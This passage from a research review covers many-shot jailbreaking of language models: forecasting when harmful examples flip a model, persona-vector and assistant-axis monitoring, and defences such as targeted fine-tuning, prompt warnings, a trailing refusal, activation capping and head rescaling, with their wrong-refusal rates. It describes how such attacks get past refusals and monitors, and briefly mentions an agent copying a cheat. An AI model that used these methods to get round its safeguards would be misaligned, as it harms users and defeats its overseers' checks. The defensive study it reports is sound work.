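| 205 | 67 | 72.7 | over 99 | 67.6 |

The forecast is good for deceptive requests and very poor for discriminatory ones. Its success on deceptive requests is partly luck, because it requires an α of about 1.4, while the formula's derivation only works for values below 1.

The forecast also depends heavily on a few rare answers. If the rate for deceptive requests at 8 shots had been 0.8% instead of 1.2%, the forecast for 205 shots would have been 51% instead of 67%. Negative log-likelihoods would be a steadier basis for a forecast, but they can fall while a model continues to refuse, so the forecast could wrongly predict a shift.

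Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, try to predict a shift without measuring a curve. Their formula compares activations for the conversation so far with average activations for good and bad statements, and estimates how much good output a model will produce before it turns bad. The formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, but guessing an immediate turn every time would have been right in 13. The models had at most 410 million weights, and the formula concerns a model's own output, not the number of examples in its prompt.

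### Equal answers, unequal resistance

A model's current answer may not show how easily further examples will change it. A person who has seen one head in two coin tosses and a person who has seen 20 heads in 40 would both put the chance of heads at 50%. After one more head, a standard Bayesian calculation raises the first estimate to 60% and the second only to 51%.

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used coin tosses to look for this difference in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model either a full record of earlier tosses or a summary of the totals, then added new tosses. They measured how far the model's estimate moved and used this to calculate how many new tosses the old evidence was equivalent to.

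An ideal reasoner would give 64 old coin tosses the same weight as 64 new ones, whether the old tosses were presented as a record or as a summary. In the models, the 64 old tosses counted as much as 20 to 53 new ones when presented as a record and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the totals in a reasoning step, the old tosses counted as much as 58 to 67 new ones in both forms.

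Li and colleagues steered models towards the answer that a real record would have produced. The steered answers were especially easy to undo in the two models with 8 billion weights, where 16 new tosses wiped out the effect but a neutral passage of the same length did not. The effect persisted in another model, which replaces most of its attention layers with a different design.

This is a problem for the flip-point formula, which treats steering as a shift that stays constant as evidence accumulates. Coin tosses are very different from personality questions, so the result doesn't overturn the fits on those questions. But it means two models with the same rate of harmful answers at 8 shots could need very different numbers of further shots to flip.

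### Reading a trait from activations

A forecast from activations needs a direction that represents the behaviour of interest. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a way to find and use such directions in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and many researchers have since adopted it. The usual recipe for a trait such as dishonesty is:

1. Write several system prompts that ask for the trait and several that ask for its opposite.
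2. Have the model answer the same questions under both sets of prompts.
3. Use another model to discard answers that don't show the requested behaviour. *Persona Matters* (2026), for example, keeps only answers that score at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence.
4. At one layer, average the activations over the words of each answer, then over all the answers in each set.
5. Subtract the average for the opposite from the average for the trait. The result is the persona vector, v.

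Researchers can use the vector for monitoring or for steering. If h is the model's activation at the same layer, then:

reading = h · v

steered activation = h + βv

A higher reading means the activation points further in the direction of the trait. β sets the steering strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses both reading and steering to study how models share money and decide whether to cooperate.

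A forecast has to use a reading from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes a display that works this way. It shows users readings for six behaviours of Llama 3.1 8B and can update as soon as the user sends a message.

A task vector represents what to do with the next question, while a persona vector represents how the model answers and is derived from its own answers to many unrelated questions. For example, an assistant that names capitals rudely instead of politely is doing the same task with a different persona.

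Harmful examples could change both. A rise in the persona reading would therefore show that the prompt had moved the model towards a trait, but not that the examples had their effect through this direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) cautions that such vectors summarise a model's representations and are not a full account of the mechanism. The directions are also not fully separate. In *Stories in Space* (2026), which tracks related directions for emotions as a model reads a story, steering towards sadness also affected anger.

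### Do the readings predict harmful answers?

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested a broader direction on three open models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and averaged its activations for each character. They then subtracted the average across all characters from the ordinary assistant's activations. The resulting axis measures how close a model is to its usual assistant persona.

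To test whether the axis predicts harm, the researchers had the models play a character while answering a harmless question, took a reading on the axis from that answer, and then asked a harmful question. They used 2,750 opening exchanges and 440 harmful questions to compare each reading with the rate of harmful answers that followed.

The correlation between the readings and harm was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the readings accounted for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation in harm. Models that stayed close to the assistant persona very rarely gave harmful answers. Moving away from it was a much weaker sign of harm, because many other characters are harmless. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

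Readings for a specific trait might separate the angel from the demon better than a general distance does. But the correlation comes from comparing very different characters, which probably makes prediction easier. A monitor for many-shot prompts would have to detect smaller differences, such as between a prompt 10 shots short of a flip and one 10 shots past it.

Steering gives some evidence that the axis affects behaviour rather than merely tracking it. When prompts told the models to adopt a harmful character, they gave harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5% of the time. Pushing activations towards the assistant end significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers, and pushing them the other way raised it slightly.

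The readings also depended mostly on the latest message. Lu and colleagues found that the content of a user's message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how much it changed from the previous answer. An early reading may therefore be little help in predicting where a conversation will be several turns later. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code, but drifted away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked about the model's own nature.

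### When a direction changes its meaning

Monitoring relies on a direction meaning the same thing at the end of a long prompt as it did when researchers found it. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) show that this meaning can change. They found a direction in the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 that separated true answers from false ones when the model saw each question on its own. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. After that, false answers looked true along the same direction. A direction for ethical answers also flipped.

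The researchers next built a more robust direction that still separated true from false on opposite day. During long role-playing conversations, it still worked for general science questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic. In one role play, the assistant made mystical claims about chakras and finally described itself as a god. Afterwards, the model still answered 95% of the science questions correctly, but its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero. A monitor tested only on general questions would have seemed reliable while being wrong about the conversation's topic.

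Replaying a script written by another model had much the same effect as a conversation the model had itself. A many-shot prompt also uses a scripted conversation. Science-fiction stories that the prompt clearly presented as fiction changed the direction much less, just as harmful documents affected Gemini's answers much less than harmful examples did.

Steering was unreliable for the same reason. The same intervention sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues studied truth and ethics and did not test persona vectors, which may be more stable. In their tests, the reversals were strongest in the largest Gemma 3 model, somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter model. If persona vectors behave the same way, a monitor that works on a small model could be less reliable on a larger one.

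## Which defences work, and does knowing the mechanism help?

Some defences greatly reduce many-shot jailbreaking in tests, and the ones with the best results don't rely on task vectors. Adding a warning to the prompt cut the attack's success rate on Claude 2.0 from 61% to 2%. Placing a single refusal after the request cut it from 63.5% to 4.2% on a small open model. Research on mechanisms has led to several defences that change a model's activations, but their developers tested them on other kinds of jailbreak.

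### Training against the attack

Anil and colleagues tracked how the many-shot curve changed during ordinary post-training of Anthropic's models. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both raised the intercept, which made harmful answers less likely when the prompt contained few examples. Neither lowered the exponent or noticeably raised the floor, so adding examples still made harmful answers more likely at the same rate.

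They then fine-tuned models on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten examples. The desired answer was always harmless, even when the examples and the final question were not. In tests with up to 30 examples, fine-tuning raised the intercept but hardly changed the exponent. Reinforcement learning had the same effect on a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family, even when many-shot attacks made up half of the training prompts.

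Whether a higher intercept is enough depends on how long a prompt the model accepts. The table shows how long a prompt has to be before a harmful response reaches a negative log-likelihood of 1, a probability of 37%. It uses an invented exponent of 0.5, a floor of zero, and about 340 tokens per shot, as in the longest attacks on Claude 2.0.

| Intercept | Shots needed | Prompt length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
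| 8 | 64 | 22,000 |
| 16 | 256 | 87,000 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 350,000 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 1.4 million |

If the model accepts 200,000 tokens, raising the intercept from 8 to 32 makes this attack too long to fit. If the developer extends the window to a million tokens, the attack fits again. An attacker may also be able to lower the intercept. Anil and colleagues found that combining many-shot prompting with another jailbreak made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length they tried. If such a combination lowered the intercept from 64 to 32, the attack would fit in a million tokens.

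The targeted fine-tuning also stopped harmless examples from making harmless answers more likely. The model had already learned to give such answers, so the examples had little to add. Their lack of effect doesn't have to mean that the model had lost some of its in-context learning.

### A flatter curve on a small model

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery report better results. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with an appropriate reply, and the rest were ordinary conversations and number sequences meant to preserve in-context learning.

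They also tested a simpler defence, in which the company hosting a model strips the user and assistant labels from anything a user sends. An attacker then has to write the invented conversation with imitation labels. Half of the attacks in the training data used such labels.

The table shows the percentage of answers to the longest attacks (48 shots, or 28 for set C) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged acceptable. The training data included other examples from set A and from the insults.

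| Test set | No defence | Labels stripped | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests A | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful requests B | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful requests C | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insults | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

Fine-tuning raised the negative log-likelihood of bad answers and made it fall less as the researchers added examples. On three of the four sets, it stopped falling. On set A it kept falling slowly, and the researchers projected that the attack would start to work again at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens.

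Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from Anthropic's result to the imitation labels in their training data. Without those labels, the model didn't resist kinds of attack that were missing from its training. Prompt length may matter too. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and tested up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 and tested up to 48, so they didn't check whether the flat curve continues beyond the lengths seen in training. Their prompts also stayed within about 8,000 tokens, while Kim and colleagues used up to 128,000 with the same model.

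Removing the labels may protect only weaker models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama resisted the attack partly because it couldn't identify the speaker in the imitation format. Claude 2.0 was able to identify the speaker, and unusual labels, if anything, made the attack slightly more effective on it.

The drawbacks of the fine-tuning appear small. The model did as well as before on a task where it had to infer a rule about odd and even numbers from up to 64 examples. This is weak evidence about in-context learning in general, because the task is narrow and the training data included number sequences. The model also refused fewer harmless requests. In long everyday conversations, however, Claude preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22% of the time.

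Suppressing one direction in a model's activations is often enough to stop it refusing. Coalson and Hong (2026) address this with another kind of training in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. They find such a direction, remove it and train the model to refuse without it, repeating this until the model has several independent ways to refuse.

After this training, six kinds of attack succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, and the models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests. None of these attacks relied on many examples. Backup routes to refusal also help only if something triggers them, and probes of models under example-based attacks suggest the models may not detect the harm at all.

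### Warnings and refusals in the prompt

Anil and colleagues also tried changing the prompt before it reached Claude 2.0. They used 256 harmful questions and attacks of 8 to 205 shots. One defence placed a warning before the user's message and a shorter reminder after it, telling the model that it might face a trick and was free to refuse. At 205 shots, this cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Another defence placed 20 harmful questions with refusals before the message, and lowered the rate only to 54%.

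These results don't establish that warnings work better than examples, because the defences also differed in position, and only the warning had a part after the harmful examples. The harmful examples also outnumbered the refusals ten to one, and Anil and colleagues consider it impractical to keep adding refusals to match longer attacks. The warning may have made the model too cautious on harmless tasks, but they left testing this to future work.

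### One refusal after the request

Chen and colleagues developed a defence that adds a single refusal at the end of the prompt. They first studied how harmful examples change a model's activations. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they placed between 1 and 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request, recorded the activation at the last token, and plotted it on a two-dimensional map built from isolated harmful and harmless prompts.

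With one example, the request appeared among the harmful prompts on the map. It moved gradually as the number of examples grew, and with 16 it appeared among the harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues found that harmful examples took a model's activations further from those of a model steered not to refuse. The two findings seem to conflict, but both can be true because a map designed to separate harmful from harmless prompts doesn't show movement in other directions.

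Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as implicit fine-tuning. On this view, reading N harmful examples changes the request's activation, Z, in roughly the way that a training step on those examples would:

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z · ∇Lᵢ

Here ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the model's error on example i, which fine-tuning uses to adjust the weights. ∇Z describes how the request's activation changes with the weights, and η is the step size.

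This derivation has two weaknesses. It assumes that the examples act like a training step, so it can't be evidence that they do. It also divides the sum by N, and the resulting average is about the same for 100 similar examples as for 10, so the predicted drift wouldn't grow with the number of examples unless η grew too. Chen and colleagues set out to explain that growth. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on the same examples and check whether its activations moved the same way, but they report no such comparison.

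The SafeEnd defence is based on the idea that if harmful examples act like harmful training, a refusal should act like a step of safety training. It adds one fixed example after the user's request, a question about getting around security checks followed by a short refusal. The table shows the percentage of many-shot attacks on HarmBench requests that succeeded. The training defence is MUSE, which trains a model on attacks spread over several turns.

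| Model | No defence | Ten refusals in the prompt | MUSE | One refusal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5 | 34.0 | 14.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 9.7 | – | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 9.8 | – | 4.2 |

The defence remained effective as the attacks grew from 32 to 256 shots. It also cut the success rate of two multi-turn attacks to zero on every model, from as high as 100% on GPT-4o. The models' scores on ordinary benchmarks didn't collapse, as they would have if the models had reached zero by replying to the added example instead of the request.

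With the defence, no model lost more than 0.7 points on seven benchmarks of general ability and long-document reading. For example, Llama's accuracy on school mathematics went from 78.1% to 77.8%. Llama wrongly refused 9.2% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, compared with 9.0% without the defence and 28.0% with MUSE. On another set of harmless prompts, Qwen's rate of wrong refusals doubled, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds to each answer.

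Only one of the seven benchmarks, LongBench v2, includes tasks that require learning from many examples, and Chen and colleagues report only its overall score. The added refusal could lower performance more on those tasks, because it interrupts the pattern that the examples establish.

### Implicit fine-tuning or recency?

The proposed explanation is hard to reconcile with the order in which language models process text. They process it from left to right, so a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Text added after a request can therefore change the answer, but not the activations the model computed for the request. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this property in designing a jailbreak detector in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*.

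Chen and colleagues write the total shift in the request's activation, for a request x, as the sum of a harmful part and a safe part:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

The refusal comes after the request, so the safe part is exactly zero. The defence must therefore act at later positions, either on the refusal's tokens or on those where the model begins its answer. Implicit fine-tuning could in principle happen there, but Chen and colleagues report no measurements of activations with the refusal in place.

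On Llama, putting the refusal at the start of the prompt cut the success rate only from 63.5% to 58.0%, and putting it in the middle of the harmful examples cut the rate to 42.5%. Those are the positions where the refusal can change the request's activations, yet it worked far better at the end.

Recency explains this pattern more simply. If a model gives extra weight to the most recent text, a refusal just before the answer should matter more than a refusal thousands of tokens earlier. Induction heads could contribute by copying the opening of the latest reply. Recency would also help explain why Anthropic's warning, which ended with a reminder after the attack, worked so much better than 20 refusals at the start.

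The formula for implicit fine-tuning doesn't predict an effect of order, because a sum is the same in any order. Simple Bayesian updating has the same problem. Chen and colleagues argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because it produces an unusually large update, but then a refusal at the start of the prompt should also work.

The evidence for recency is still weak. A refusal at the end of the prompt is recent, but it also comes between the request and the answer, and that interruption may be why it works. Chen and colleagues could separate the two explanations by placing the refusal just before the request. If it worked almost as well there, the interruption would not be necessary.

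### Limiting and rescaling activations

Defences that change activations have a clearer link to research on mechanisms. Lu and colleagues used their assistant axis to stop models from drifting too far from the usual assistant persona. At chosen layers, they replace the activation h with:

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest reading allowed. If τ is 5, a reading of 3 becomes 5 and a reading of 7 stays the same. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the readings from 912,000 sample responses.

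On Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% when prompts told the models to play a harmful character. Scores for mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence did not fall. But such prompts succeed so often without the defence that a 60% cut would still leave success rates of roughly 26 to 35%. The researchers chose the best settings using the same prompts and benchmarks, so the benefit may be smaller on new ones. In a very long prompt, what the axis represents might also change, as it did for directions for truth and ethics in role-playing conversations.

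Other defences target individual attention heads. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) looked for heads that contribute to one attack, which rewords a request. They compared the model's internal pathways when the attack succeeded and when it failed, and picked heads that stood out in the successes. Ablating these heads lowered the attack's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, while ablating random heads lowered it by about 1 to 2.

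For the full defence, they learned how much to rescale each part of these heads' outputs, fine-tuned the model with the rescaling in place, and then removed the rescaling. The table shows the results as percentages. Wrong refusals are refusals of harmless prompts that look suspicious.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Wrong refusals before | Wrong refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
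| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 8 | 28.9 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 8 | 12.9 | 70.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 | 19 | 70.5 | 88.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28 | 9 | 43.5 | 69.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning needs no information about attention heads. One version cut the attack's success rate to 3% on Llama and zero on Qwen, but the models wrongly refused 80.3% and 98.5% of the suspicious-looking prompts, respectively. Knowing which heads to change therefore gave a better trade-off in these two models, though that trade-off still had significant drawbacks.

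*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses training to choose which attention heads to adjust. The method rescales the outputs of 20% of a model's heads while the model reads the prompt, by amounts that depend on the text. With only 30 training prompts, it raised the share of attacks rejected, averaged across five models, from 71.2% to 96.6%. The models still answered 97.7% of ordinary requests, and their general knowledge was unaffected.

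Obidov and colleagues also measured how much choosing the right heads helps. When they rescaled every head, the models rejected 92.3% of attacks. Rescaling only the heads chosen by the ASGuard method raised this to 94.7%, and letting training choose the heads raised it to 96.6%. In this comparison, analysing the mechanism helped, but training found a slightly better set of heads without that analysis.

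Partial rescaling doesn't always work. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), multiplying the outputs of important heads by 0.5, 1.5 or 2 had weak and inconsistent effects. Ablating well-chosen heads reduced harmful answers much more and mostly preserved harmless behaviour. Rescaling may have had weak effects because the multipliers were fixed. A version of AttentionSwitch with fixed multipliers rejected only 82.9% of attacks. Ablating the wrong heads can also make a jailbreak more successful, as it did with some of the refusal heads that Deng and colleagues found in Llama 2.

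None of these studies measured how the intervention affects learning as the number of examples grows. If AttentionSwitch chose heads without regard to function vectors, its selection would include about a fifth of the function-vector heads. Rescaling is milder than ablation, so the harm to learning from examples might be small, but a general-knowledge test could easily fail to detect it.

Ackerman and Panickssery found that the user and assistant vectors they tried disrupted in-context learning, so they trained Llama to use them. Llama learned to identify the words marked as the assistant's, but this skill didn't carry over to resisting the attack. No version reliably did better than fine-tuning alone.

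### Filters on inputs and outputs

Developers can build a classifier that checks prompts or answers without a theory of how examples affect a model. The classifier doesn't change the model, so it interferes with in-context learning mainly by blocking harmless prompts by mistake.

The choice of classifier matters a lot. Chen and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable. It only reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama from 63.5% to 56.5%, probably because many-shot prompts consist of ordinary sentences.

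A filter that judges content should do much better. Chen and colleagues built their attacks from examples that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 had marked as unsafe, so it would have flagged every example if it had checked them one at a time. It would also have blocked every successful answer, because the researchers counted an attack as successful when Llama Guard judged the answer harmful. But the study's design guarantees both results, so they provide no information about harmful text that Llama Guard misses.

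Hu and colleagues built a detector that uses activations instead of text. They copied activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones to see which would trigger a refusal. The effect was strongest just after the harmful word, in the middle layers, and weaker at the end of the prompt. Their detector therefore uses activations from throughout the prompt, not just from the last token. It caught more than 85% of one kind of automated attack and more than 97% of another, at a setting that also flagged 10% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts.

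The main tests of this detector didn't include many-shot attacks, where harmful examples come before the request and can change how the model represents it. But later text can't change the activations of the first harmful question, so a detector that scans the whole prompt might catch the early examples even if the final request looks harmless.

Filters are less suited to catching broad changes in a model's behaviour. A filter for weapons or fraud would let through Gemini's advice to a lonely person to cut off friends and family. An agent that copies a teammate's cheat may produce code that looks ordinary. To catch such cases, a classifier would have to judge whether the answer is good for the user or whether the code does the assigned task.

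### How hard have researchers tried to break them?

A defence may work only until attackers learn about it. The table shows which defences have faced attackers who adapt to them, and whether each defence came from research on a mechanism.

| Defence | Did a mechanism suggest it? | Many-shot attacks? | Attackers who adapt? | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's targeted training | No | Yes, up to 30 shots | No | Anthropic models of unpublished size |
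| Fine-tuning and stripped labels | Partly, confusion between speakers | Yes, up to 48 shots | Only by using imitation labels | 8 billion weights |
| Several refusal directions | Yes | No | Automated searches for a wording that works | Five models, including one with 7 billion weights |
| Warning before and after | No | Yes, up to 205 shots | No | Claude 2.0 |
| One refusal at the end | Yes, but the evidence fits recency better | Yes, up to 256 shots | No | 7 and 8 billion weights, and commercial models |
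| Limit on persona drift | Yes | No | No | 32 and 70 billion weights |
| ASGuard | Yes | No | Yes, in tests by Obidov and colleagues | 7 to 9 billion weights |
| AttentionSwitch | Partly, specialised heads | No | Yes | 7 to 27 billion weights |
| Activation detector | Yes | Not in the main tests | Yes, one type | 7 and 8 billion weights |

Of the defences in the table, only the imitation labels have been tested against a many-shot attack designed to get around them. The warning and the single refusal are fixed text, so an attacker who knew of them could look for prompts that counteract them. Their low attack success rates of 2% and about 4% therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the defence.

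Obidov and colleagues used two kinds of attack to search for prompts that worked against the defended models. AttentionSwitch rejected 85.2% of these attacks, compared with 96.6% in the ordinary tests, although the mix of attacks also differed. Under the same conditions, ASGuard rejected 65.7% and the undefended models rejected 59.2%.
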